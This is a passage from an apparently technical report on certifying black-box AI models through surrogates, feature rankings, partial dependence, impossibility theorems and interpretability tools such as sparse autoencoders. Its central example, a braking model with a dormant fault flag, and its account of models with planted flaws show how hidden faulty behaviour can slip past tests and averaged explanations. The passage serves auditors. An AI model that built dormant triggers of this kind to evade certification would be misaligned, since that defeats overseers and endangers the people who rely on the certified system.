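overall disagreement = Σ (share of inputs in region k) × (disagreement in region k)

For the braking tree, the two regions could be "flag off" and "flag on". The tree is never wrong in the first and wrong 10% of the time in the second, so the overall disagreement is 0.9999 × 0% + 0.0001 × 10%, or 0.001%. A certifier who saw the regional figures would notice the 10%.

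In 2022 Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such gaps between groups of people. They used four datasets and trained two black boxes on each, a logistic regression and a neural network. They then fitted two global surrogates to each black box, an additive model and a small decision tree, and scored them on data that neither model had seen. For each surrogate they calculated:

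largest gap = overall fidelity − fidelity in the worst-served group

The table gives the results in percentage points of agreement, averaged over five runs.

| Data and groups | Additive model of logistic regression | Tree of logistic regression | Additive model of network | Tree of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law students passing the bar, by race | 0.9 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
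| Deaths in intensive care, by sex | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Most of the fidelity gaps are small. The large ones are all in the law-school data, which has five racial groups, while the other datasets have two each. Both gaps above 10 points came from imitating the neural network. In those cases, an applicant who reported only the overall fidelity would have badly overstated how well the surrogate described the network's decisions for at least one group. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest, so a certifier who checked only the smallest groups could miss it.

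The choice of score can also hide a gap between groups. For the tree that imitated logistic regression in intensive care, the agreement rates for men and women differed by 1.2 points. The difference was 8.1 points when Balagopalan and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which depends on how well the tree ranks patients by the risk the black box gives them.

They also proved an exact result for certifiers who want to use a surrogate to check for unequal treatment. Suppose a lender's surrogate approves men 3 percentage points more often than the black box does, and women 2 points less often. The gap in approval rates will then be 5 points more favourable to men in the surrogate than in the black box. In general, the distortion equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, with overestimates counted as positive and underestimates as negative. A surrogate with high overall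 fidelity can still distort the gap in this way.

Training the trees on equal numbers from each group did not reliably help. It looked promising for the network on intensive care patients, but it made the gap substantially larger for logistic regression on the same patients. Balancing the training data therefore does not replace measuring fidelity in the underrepresented group.

Burger found a similar problem in November 2026 with local surrogates, which imitate a model around a single input. Burger took 50 points close to a neural network's decision boundary and fitted a simple model to the network's outputs around each. The squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the point the surrogate was meant to explain, the worst match of the three regions measured. Only 4.3% of the test inputs were that close, while 78.3% were in the outermost region, where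 the match was best.

Applicants could report fidelity separately for each operating condition, and a certifier would be wise to ask them to. For the braking model, though, a random sample of 10,000 cases contains only one flagged case on average, which is too few to measure fidelity. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise did not examine combinations such as race and sex together, because the samples would have been too small. Rare failures often need a combination of conditions, and the braking failure needs both a fault flag and an imminent collision.

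### Surrogates with the same score

Linear surrogates with equal fidelity can give different accounts of the same black box, just as the trees that Zhou and colleagues fitted to a single forest did. In another of Burger's experiments, a random forest predicted people's incomes from six features. Burger fitted linear surrogates around 250 individuals, using five ways of drawing nearby inputs from the recorded data. The surrogates' average squared disagreement with the forest was almost the same for all five, between 0.00641 and 0.00658. Yet repeating the draw changed which feature ranked first for 8% of the individuals, and shuffling each feature's values separately, which broke up the usual combinations of features, changed it for 20%.

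Neither surrogate is necessarily mistaken. If the forest's behaviour is not linear, different linear surrogates can fit it about equally well. But a party with an interest in the outcome can pick whichever of several equally faithful surrogates makes the model look best. A certifier who receives one surrogate and one score can't tell whether this has happened.

### Inputs that stay dormant during the test

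If a condition never occurs in the test data, a larger sample of the same data does not help. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove this in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* by constructing two models that no test on such data can tell apart.

The first model calculates a score s(x) and decides according to whether the score is above a threshold. The second uses the same score plus one extra term:

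s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x)

Here v is an input that is 0 in every case the test could contain, and W is a large number. During the test, W × v is always 0, so the two models give the same scores and decisions. Any figure calculated from the inputs, the correct answers and the models' outputs must therefore be the same for both, including accuracy and calibration (whether events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time). Once the models are in use, v is 1 in some cases, which shifts the second model's score by W and changes its decisions.

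The theorem states that such a pair exists for any loss of accuracy below 50 percentage points. In a numerical check on synthetic data with W = 8, both models were 82.4% accurate in the test and made the same predictions. When the dormant input became active, the second model's accuracy fell to 40.9%.

The braking model is an example of this construction. Suppose a sound model brakes whenever the score 2 − t is above 0, and the faulty one uses 2 − t − 2s, where the fault flag s is 1 when on and 0 when off. The two scores are equal when the flag is off, but when it is on the faulty score is −t, which is never above 0, so the faulty model never brakes. If the flag is off in every test case, no statistic from the test can distinguish the two models.

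A second theorem covers nearly dormant inputs. If the standard deviation of v in the test data is at most ε, the test results for the two models differ by an amount that shrinks to zero as ε does. A flag that is on in 1 case out of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01. In the braking example, the sound model would be more accurate than the faulty one by 0.00001.

Whether an explanation solves the problem depends on its kind. Shakhovska and colleagues use the model's internal structure to measure how strongly its score responds to each input, and in their check this measure clearly separated the sound model from the faulty one. A surrogate tree fitted to sampled outputs would not separate them. Both models produce the same outputs on the test data, so the same procedure would give the same tree for both, with the same fidelity score. The theorem therefore counts against global surrogates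 of this kind as much as against accuracy tests.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the faulty model requires access to its internal structure. If a vendor doesn't allow that, they say, certification against this kind of failure has to move to a setting that does, such as an audit at the vendor's premises. This conclusion goes further than their proof, which concerns data sampled from the test conditions. A certifier who can run the model can also choose other inputs. She can set the fault flag to 1, enter a time to collision of 1 second, and see that the model doesn't brake. This test requires the model's outputs but not its weights.

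Choosing inputs works well here because there is one flag and she knows about it. If the failure needed a particular combination of 40 yes-or-no inputs, there would be about a trillion combinations to try, and reading the model's structure might be the only practical way to find it, though even that can fail. In a linear model, the weight on a dormant input is visible whatever the other inputs are, but a neural network can contain units that are inactive on all ordinary inputs, and measuring its sensitivity only on those inputs could miss them.

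A recent experiment tested how well an examiner can find a model's flaws by choosing its inputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records of stroke patients and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, examined every model three times. It could enter any patient data it chose and see the prediction, but it could not see the weights. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A script the researchers wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

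These flaws were much easier to find than a rare failure. The groups whose risk the flawed models underestimated contained 6% to 13% of the patients, while the fault flag is on in 0.01% of cases. The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for. The one flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed in all three attempts was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or minor alarms, and 60% of the reported problems that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. The experiment shows that examiners can detect some serious flaws from outputs alone, but it doesn't measure how often they would detect rare or unexpected kinds of flaws.

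The same study shows that a surrogate with a higher score can be harder to read. GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model, and these had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an additive surrogate that the researchers fitted. But GPT-6 Astra's surrogates typically had 128 terms, against 42 in the researchers' version, and Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could not take in such a description at a glance. They also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two networks, which raised the average R² only from 0.947 to 0.951. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this does not show whether the weights would help an examiner find a dormant one.

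### Why a much simpler surrogate must differ somewhere

Rudin argued that avoiding these difficulties with a simple surrogate that matches the black box on every possible input would defeat the purpose, because the surrogate could then replace the black box. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) makes a related argument mathematically, using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that calculates it.

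Rao's theorem concerns any explanation g that is simpler than the model f by more than a fixed constant c:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

To prove this, suppose g matched f on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) would be at most K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The theorem is of little help in certifying a particular model. It guarantees that the surrogate and the model differ on at least one input, but does not show where they differ, on how many inputs, or whether any of the differences matters. The surrogate might differ from the braking model only at a time to collision of 400 seconds, or only in the ten cases where the car fails to brake. The differences might also all lie outside the operating conditions and have no bearing on the approval.

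She also can't easily tell whether the theorem applies. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general, and a network's size is a poor guide to it. The braking network could have millions of weights, but a tree with two questions matches its function perfectly. Rao's result does not rule out a simple, exact explanation of a large network whose behaviour is simple.

Rao also gives a lower limit for the worst error of a surrogate that is too simple. The limit is the smallest possible difference between the right output and any wrong one. With yes-or-no outputs, the limit adds nothing beyond the fact that the surrogate is wrong somewhere. With numerical outputs, a wrong answer can be arbitrarily close to the right one, so the limit can be practically zero.

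A result that looks stronger concerns functions whose yes-or-no outputs are random. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, such a function has a table of about a million outputs. Rao states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table will almost certainly get at least a quarter of the outputs wrong. The proof multiplies the number of possible explanations by the chance that a given one does better, but this product is small only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, so the proof supports the result only for those. In any case, developers train models to find regularities, so the models' behaviour should be far from random.

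Rao concludes from these limits that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This is plausible for very complex models, but a certifier would first have to settle what counts as negligible. Rao distinguishes the average error over a distribution of inputs from the worst error on any input. A limit on the worst error also limits the average, but the reverse is not true. The braking tree without the flag has an average error of 0.00001 and a worst error of 1, the largest possible.

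## Ranking features by average importance and plotting average effects

An applicant can also describe a black box without a surrogate, by ranking the model's features or plotting how its output changes as one feature changes. Both methods use the model's own outputs, so they avoid the errors a surrogate can introduce. But they usually average over cases, and the standard rankings put the braking model's fault flag last.

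### Permutation importance

Permutation importance answers the question, "How much worse would the model do if it received the wrong values for one feature?" The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001. Developers take a table of recorded cases and calculate the model's average error. They then shuffle one column, so that each case receives some other case's value for that feature, and calculate the error again. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, write the score as the difference:

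importance of feature j = (1/N) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − (1/N) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for case i, and L is the penalty for the model's error. A common variant measures how often shuffling changes the model's output, without using the correct answers.

In the braking example, shuffling the fault flag changes the output only if the case gets a different flag value and a collision is under 2 seconds away. This happens with probability 2 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 0.1, or in about 2 in 100,000 cases. Shuffling the time to collision moves 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 of the cases across the 2-second line, and the flag is nearly always off, so the output changes in about 18 in 100 cases. The time to collision therefore scores 9,000 times as high as the flag.

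The original version, which measures error, is even less helpful because on average it gives the flag a score of exactly zero. Shuffling moves the flag from some cases to others, but ten cases in a million still combine a fault with an imminent collision, and the model still fails in all ten, so the error rate doesn't change.

A modest sample wouldn't show much either. With 10,000 recorded cases, there is about an 83% chance that shuffling the flag changes no outputs.

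### Mean absolute Shapley value

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, starts from a single prediction and asks how much each feature contributed to it. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, give the formula for feature j:

φⱼ = Σ [|W|! (p − |W| − 1)! / p!] × (v(W with j added) − v(W))

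The sum runs over every set W of the other features, and p is the total number of features. The value v(W) is the model's average output when the features in W keep this case's values and the rest vary as they do in the data. The fraction weights each term so that φⱼ is the average change in v from adding feature j, over every order in which the features could be added.

Two features can be added in only two orders. For a braking case with a collision under 2 seconds away and the flag on, the average output is 0.09999 before either feature is known. Adding the flag first lowers it to 0, a change of −0.09999. Adding the time to collision first raises the average to 0.9999, and adding the flag then lowers it to 0, a change of −0.9999. The flag's Shapley value is the mean of these two changes, about −0.55. The time to collision gets about +0.45, and the two values add up to the difference between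 this output and the average output.

To rank features globally, developers average the absolute values of each feature's contributions to predictions over all cases, as *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) does for an insurance model. This average measures how far a feature typically moves a prediction.

| Time to collision | Fault flag | Cases per million | Shapley value of time | Shapley value of flag |
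|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 2 seconds | off | 99,990 | 0.90 | 0.00006 |
| under 2 seconds | on | 10 | 0.45 | **−0.55** |
| 2 seconds or more | off | 899,910 | −0.10 | 0.000005 |
| 2 seconds or more | on | 90 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Mean absolute value | | | 0.18 | 0.00002 |

SHAP correctly identifies the flag as the main reason the car did not brake in each failure, but averaging reduces 0.55 to 0.00002. Ranking features by their largest value, as a certifier might rank the terms of an additive model, would reveal the 0.55 only if the sample contained a failure.

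A variant called SAGE divides up the model's predictive performance instead of its outputs. Under the formula in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the flag's score would again be exactly zero if the penalty simply counted errors, for the same reason as with permutation importance.

### Partial-dependence plots

A partial-dependence plot answers a different question: "What would the model do on average if every case had this value?" Developers pick a value, write it into every recorded case, run the model, average the outputs and plot the result. They repeat this for other values of the same feature:

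PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to x)

The curve for the time to collision is close to 1 below 2 seconds and 0 above. The curve for the fault flag is 0.1 when the flag is off and 0 when it is on. The second plot reveals the failure because it shows that the car never brakes when the flag is on. It does so even though the flag is rarely on, because the developers set the flag to 1 in every case.

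Someone has to think to draw that plot, though. A model with 200 features has 200 such plots, and an applicant who draws them only for the ten highest-ranked features would leave out the flag. The choice of plotted values also matters. Herbinger and colleagues note that developers commonly use an evenly spaced grid, randomly chosen recorded values, or quantiles. If the flag is 0 in every sampled record, a plot based on recorded values or quantiles would have no point at 1.

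The plot still averages over every other feature. Suppose the fault flag stopped the car from braking only on ice, and 1 case in 1,000 was on ice. The curve would fall from 0.1 to 0.0999 when the flag came on, too small a drop to notice. Partial dependence therefore helps with a failure that has one rare cause, but not with one that needs two rare conditions at once.

### Opposite effects that cancel

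Common effects can also disappear from an average if they point in opposite directions. In 2023, Herbinger and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 simulated cases in which the first feature raised the outcome when the third was positive and lowered it by the same amount when the third was negative. The network learned this well, with an R² of 0.94 on new data, but the partial-dependence curve for the first feature was nearly flat. A reader would have concluded from this curve that one of the network's most influential features did nothing. A better network would not fix this, because the problem comes from averaging.

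The simplest remedy is to plot one curve per case instead of the average, as *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) proposed. In the simulation, some curves would rise and others would fall. For the fault flag, a tenth of the curves would drop from 1 to 0 and the rest would stay at 0.

These lines don't average over cases, but people can read only a limited number of them, so developers often plot a random selection. In the version with ice, only 1 line in 10,000 would drop, so a plot of 1,000 lines would have about a 90% chance of including none that do. Each line also varies only one feature, so a failure that needs two unusual values shows up only if a recorded case already has one of them.

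Herbinger and colleagues propose separate plots for different regions of the data. Their method, GADGET, splits the data much like a decision tree, but chooses the splits that make the individual curves within each region as similar as possible. In the simulation, it split the third feature at about 0, which separated the rising lines from the falling ones. They prove that no such differences remain within any region if the user lets GADGET split on every feature involved and run long enough.

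In practice people stop splitting much earlier, because a report with hundreds of regions is hard to read. The result for the braking model would depend on which effect the developers examined. If they examined the fault flag, a split at 2 seconds would produce one region where the curve falls from 1 to 0. If they examined the time to collision, only 1 curve in 10,000 would differ from the rest. In a realistic model, GADGET would probably stop before separating that curve from the others, just as a surrogate tree would.

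### Impossible inputs

Shuffling, like inventing inputs for a surrogate tree, can produce impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, which they later expanded with Zhou, that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men. The training data contained no such records, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations, but they count towards the importance score as much as its predictions for real patients.

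Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on simulated data for which they knew the right ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and neural networks trained on this data gave the correlated pair more importance than the other three features with a weight of 1, and often more than a feature with a weight of 1.2. Without the correlation, the rankings were correct. Linear models ranked the features correctly either way because they extrapolate linearly and the true relationship was linear.

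Borgonovo and colleagues confirmed the problem more recently by fitting a linear regression with interaction terms to a well-known dataset of Boston house prices. Permutation importance ranked the share of land zoned for large plots first, with a score of about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. Allowing only realistic shuffles reduced the score to 0.72. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

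SHAP has the same weakness, because it also mixes values from different cases. For one house, valued at $8,800 in the old census data, the regression predicted $6,000, but SHAP attributed $448,000 to the local tax rate. One of the predictions used to calculate this figure was a price of minus $1 million.

To keep the shuffles realistic, Borgonovo and colleagues predict each feature from the others and shuffle only what the prediction fails to explain. They do this on a transformed scale that keeps each feature within its recorded range. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on one another. Hooker and Mentch also suggest retraining the model without the feature, or with a shuffled version of it, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether shuffling a feature forces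 the model to extrapolate enough to distort the feature's score, though data with many features must first be reduced to fewer dimensions.

Accumulated local effects are the equivalent remedy for plots. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed them as a replacement for partial dependence. Developers divide a feature's range into intervals. For the cases in each interval, they move the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge, average the change in output, and add up these averages from left to right:

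ALEⱼ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [f(xᵢ with feature j at zₖ) − f(xᵢ with feature j at zₖ₋₁)]

The outer sum covers the intervals up to x, and the inner sum covers the nₖ cases in interval k, which runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. No case moves further than the width of its interval, so the inputs stay close to real ones. But the method still averages within each interval, so opposite effects can cancel there as they do in a partial-dependence plot. These curves are also difficult to turn into a ranking. When Borgonovo and colleagues tried it on Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the scores depended on the choice of intervals and did not reproduce the correct order.

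Realistic shuffling has a serious drawback for certification, because the data don't show whether a missing combination is impossible or is permitted but hasn't happened yet. Suppose the fault flag is on in a fifth of the recorded cases but never when a collision is near. Ordinary shuffling would create the missing combination, as TREPAN does, and change the output in 2% of cases. Realistic shuffling would never create it, so the flag would get an importance score of zero. A pregnant man is a nonsensical test of a medical model, but the certifier wants to test a car with a faulty sensor and an obstacle ahead. She should use the operating conditions to decide which combinations to rule out, rather than rule out those missing from the data.

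The two kinds of shuffling can produce very different rankings. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) says they often give "drastically different results" when features are highly correlated, and that each has serious shortcomings.

### Tests on models with known defects

Researchers have planted defects in models to test whether explanations reveal them. Most of these tests use explanations of single predictions, not averaged rankings. They are still relevant to rankings, because a ranking built from local explanations can't reveal a defect that none of those explanations reveals.

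Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For some models, they added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to every training image of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the same feature to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

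The researchers then made heat maps of the pixels that mattered and compared them using a similarity score, where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. When a hand X-ray contained the tag and the model relied on it, the heat maps matched the tag's location with scores of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. The methods did poorly on the blur even when the researchers knew to look for it.

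The harder test used images without the tag, as an engineer who didn't know about it might. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps gave no warning, but their scores only partly support this. For three of the four methods, the maps from defective and normal models differed, with a similarity of just 0.35 to 0.39. But an engineer usually has only one model, so couldn't make this comparison.

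In their more direct study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warned about possible marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
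| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat less favorable toward the defective model, but only the group with both a warning and a method that tests for concepts by name clearly rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compared explanations from defective and normal models, but argued more optimistically that some methods may detect a defect that nobody has named in advance.

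Later results are similarly mixed. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) found that conventional heat maps failed to expose a classifier's reliance on planted patches. Their own method, which traces a prediction to regions of particular training images, exposed it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added coughs to the recordings used to train an emotion classifier. Their explanations found the coughs with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.92. But the recordings they explained contained the cough, and an explanation of a recording without one could not have pointed to it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) finds mixed evidence from earlier studies of how explanations affect the people who read them. Some studies found that explanations made people rely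 on an AI whether or not it was right, and others found that explanations reduced overreliance.

### The impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can't reliably show how a model's output would change if a feature changed a little. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

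The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around the case in question, and some of the comparison data must lie outside that neighbourhood. The model must also belong to a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks usually can. Under these assumptions, any test based on the scores satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

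Sensitivity is the test's guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of not reporting one that is absent. Flipping a coin achieves the same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

In the simplest case, a model with one feature, that feature's SHAP score is the prediction minus the average prediction. Someone could leave the model unchanged near this case and alter it far away, shifting the average to produce any score they liked. The score therefore can't establish what the model does nearby.

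SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Each test involved using a method to predict either whether raising a feature would raise the model's output or whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope of the model's output at the input being explained, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images.

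The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every model in the family, so SHAP may still be right about a particular model. It also doesn't cover averaged rankings or a yes-or-no flag, which can't change by a small amount. In the braking example, SHAP explains each failure well, and only the averaging loses that information.

Other research has found errors without relying on such flexible models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can't represent some very simple functions that have one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that SHAP can give no importance to a relevant feature and rank an irrelevant one above it. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes SHAP's errors to the usual choice of v, the average output in the SHAP formula, rather than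 to Shapley's rule for dividing the credit. It proposes a replacement for v that avoids the known errors.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect with over 90% probability whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output can't change faster than a known rate. The guarantee does not apply to the braking model, because its output jumps from 1 to 0, but a flag has only two settings, so it is easy to test without the guarantee.

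### What a high or low rank can show

A ranking is most useful for finding a feature that the model uses but should not. If shuffling postcodes changes many of a lender's decisions, the model uses postcodes, and the lender has to explain why. The certifier should still check that the decisions change for realistic applicants and not only for impossible ones.

A low rank is much weaker evidence, partly because "unimportant" has several meanings. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate them by asking what a score of zero would prove. It might mean that the feature has no statistical connection with the outcome, that a model could predict as well without it, or that changing it never changes this model's output. A certifier usually needs the last of these. Raskutti and colleagues define it by the largest change anywhere:

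R = sup |f(x) − f(x′)|, over all pairs x and x′ that differ only in feature j

Here "sup" means the maximum, or the limit that the differences approach if there is no maximum. For the braking model, R is 1 for both the fault flag and the time to collision. The fault flag therefore ties for first when features are ranked by R, although it is last in both of the other rankings.

In another of their examples, a model outputs the average of two features that are always equal in the data. Removing either feature would not reduce accuracy, and realistic shuffling would give both a score of zero. Yet if one is 2 while the other is 0, the output is 1 instead of 0. In a car, the two features might be readings from duplicate distance sensors, which would look unimportant until one of them broke.

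Averages of signed contributions can also mislead. Raskutti and colleagues show that a Shapley value can be zero because a feature's positive and negative contributions cancel, although they know of no evidence that this is common. In the York ventilator study, ethnicity had an average score close to zero. That is reassuring about the typical patient, but it doesn't rule out that ethnicity changed some predictions.

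An applicant may be able to lower a feature's rank without changing what the model does. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that regrouping a feature's values, for example by sorting ages into custom bands, can change the feature's rank. A certifier who relies on a ranking should therefore ask how the applicant encoded each feature and whether the order stays the same under other reasonable encodings.

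## Simplified stand-ins and readable designs for neural networks

Surrogate trees and feature rankings work best when each input means something on its own, such as time to collision or a patient's age. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers that each mean little alone. A tree that imitates an image-reading network might test whether the red value of one pixel near the left edge is above 0.4. Even if the tree matched the network well, a certifier would learn little from that test, and a slight camera movement would put the same obstacle on different pixels. Single words are only a little better, since knowing that a text contains "not" tells a reader little about its meaning.

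Researchers therefore often simplify the network's internal computation instead. They look for internal quantities that correspond to things people recognise, such as a runway edge or an unclosed bracket, and describe the network's behaviour in those terms. The description is usually still an approximation, so it can leave out what the network does in rare conditions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Interpreting activations one at a time rarely works, because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of many activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) says that this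 explanation holds in some settings and fails in others.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding those directions. Developers run the network on many inputs and record one layer's activations, h. They then train a second, smaller network on these records. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, most of which are 0. Its decoder has one direction for each feature and adds the directions up, in proportion to their strengths, to produce a reconstruction of h, written ĥ. Training minimises the average of this quantity:

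‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds a penalty for every active feature, which pushes the encoder to use only a few. People, or another AI model, then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the decoder has learned three directions: "vehicle" at (1, 0), "rain" at (0, 1) and "pedestrian" at (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal both 2 × pedestrian and 1.2 × vehicle + 1.6 × rain. Training favours the first reconstruction because its strengths add up to 2 instead of 2.8. But the calculation doesn't show whether the network itself treats this input as a pedestrian or as a vehicle in the rain. Barez and colleagues describe this uncertainty about the "true" features as a stubborn problem.

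Training an autoencoder tends to leave out a feature for the fault flag because it would improve the average very little, which is also why a short surrogate tree leaves the flag out. Developers may also reset "dead" features during training. These almost never activate and can make up 10% to 50% of a badly tuned autoencoder. The survey gives an activation rate of 0.01% as a possible cut-off for dead features, which is exactly how often the fault flag is on. Retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the features, and the rare ones vary most.

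There is also some doubt about how much the features reveal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from this year that autoencoders with random features did as well as trained ones on some standard tests. Madsen and colleagues built a rival kind of model, but another group made the finding.

### Transcoders and replacement models

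A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network without explaining how the network computed them. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention blocks move information between positions in a text, and blocks called MLPs transform the information at each position. A transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, using a small number of active features:

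z = σ(W_in h_in + b_in), then ĥ_out = W_out z + b_out

The function σ sets most of the strengths in z to 0, so each feature works like a rule that adds a certain direction to the output when a certain pattern appears in the input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also add to the outputs of later MLPs, which shortens the chains a reader has to follow.

Developers can build a replacement model by swapping every MLP for its transcoder and keeping the original attention blocks. They can then run it on a text and trace which features led to which others. In the best-known test, from 2025, the replacement for an 18-layer transformer matched the original's most likely next word on only about 50% of texts. Barez and colleagues still gave that figure in November 2026. They add that softer measures might give different results, since this one counts a near miss as a complete failure.

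Researchers can make the stand-in match the original model exactly on one chosen text. They freeze the attention patterns and some scaling factors at the original's values, and add a correction to each layer for whatever the transcoders got wrong. The corrected model has the same activations as the original, but the corrections have no readable meaning. Any dangerous behaviour that the transcoders failed to capture would be in those corrections.

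Replacement models for images have done better in some respects. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator and got pictures with the same overall composition and placement of objects, differing mostly in textures, sharp edges and small objects. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports almost unchanged classification accuracy after replacing the activations that summarise the whole image. When the activations for individual patches of the image were replaced instead, accuracy depended much more on which layers were replaced. Neither result gives much assurance about a braking system, which must detect distant pedestrians who appear as small objects in a few patches.

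A circuit is a group of connected components that carries out a particular task. Even a well-traced circuit accounts for only part of the network's behaviour on that task. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in that behaviour. Components outside the circuit may handle edge cases.

A smaller language model can serve as a cheaper stand-in for a large one. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used small models to explain individual answers from large ones, including GPT-4o (2024). The explanations were over 90% as faithful as ones made from the large model itself and cost about 11% as much. However, the method uses the small model only on inputs where both models give the same answer. This is a sensible way to save money, but a certifier would especially want explanations for inputs where the models disagree.

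### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar data

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simplified networks still match the originals on new kinds of input. The transformers it used were small even by the standards of 2023, when the paper was first posted.

The first task was matching brackets. A two-layer transformer read sequences containing 20 types of bracket and had to predict closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening ones. It trained on 200,000 sequences, nested at most 10 levels deep. Some test sequences had an arrangement of opening and closing brackets from the training data, but with different bracket types. Others had new arrangements, or deeper nesting than any training sequence.

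Attention determines which earlier positions the network draws on. It scores each earlier position by comparing two lists of numbers, a query for the current position and a key for the earlier one. In this network, each list had 32 numbers. The researchers simplified the second layer's attention in several ways. In one version, they kept only the few directions in which the lists varied most across 1,000 training sequences. In another, they replaced each list with the nearest of a small set of typical lists. They also tried leaving the lists unchanged and making each position attend only to the earlier position with the highest score.

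| Test sequences | Original's accuracy | Simplified lists | Attention to one position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements | 100% | nearly 100% agreement with just four directions | close match |
| New arrangements | nearly 100% | much less agreement | close match |
| Deeper nesting | about 75% | less agreement, and some extra errors | slightly **more** accurate than the original |

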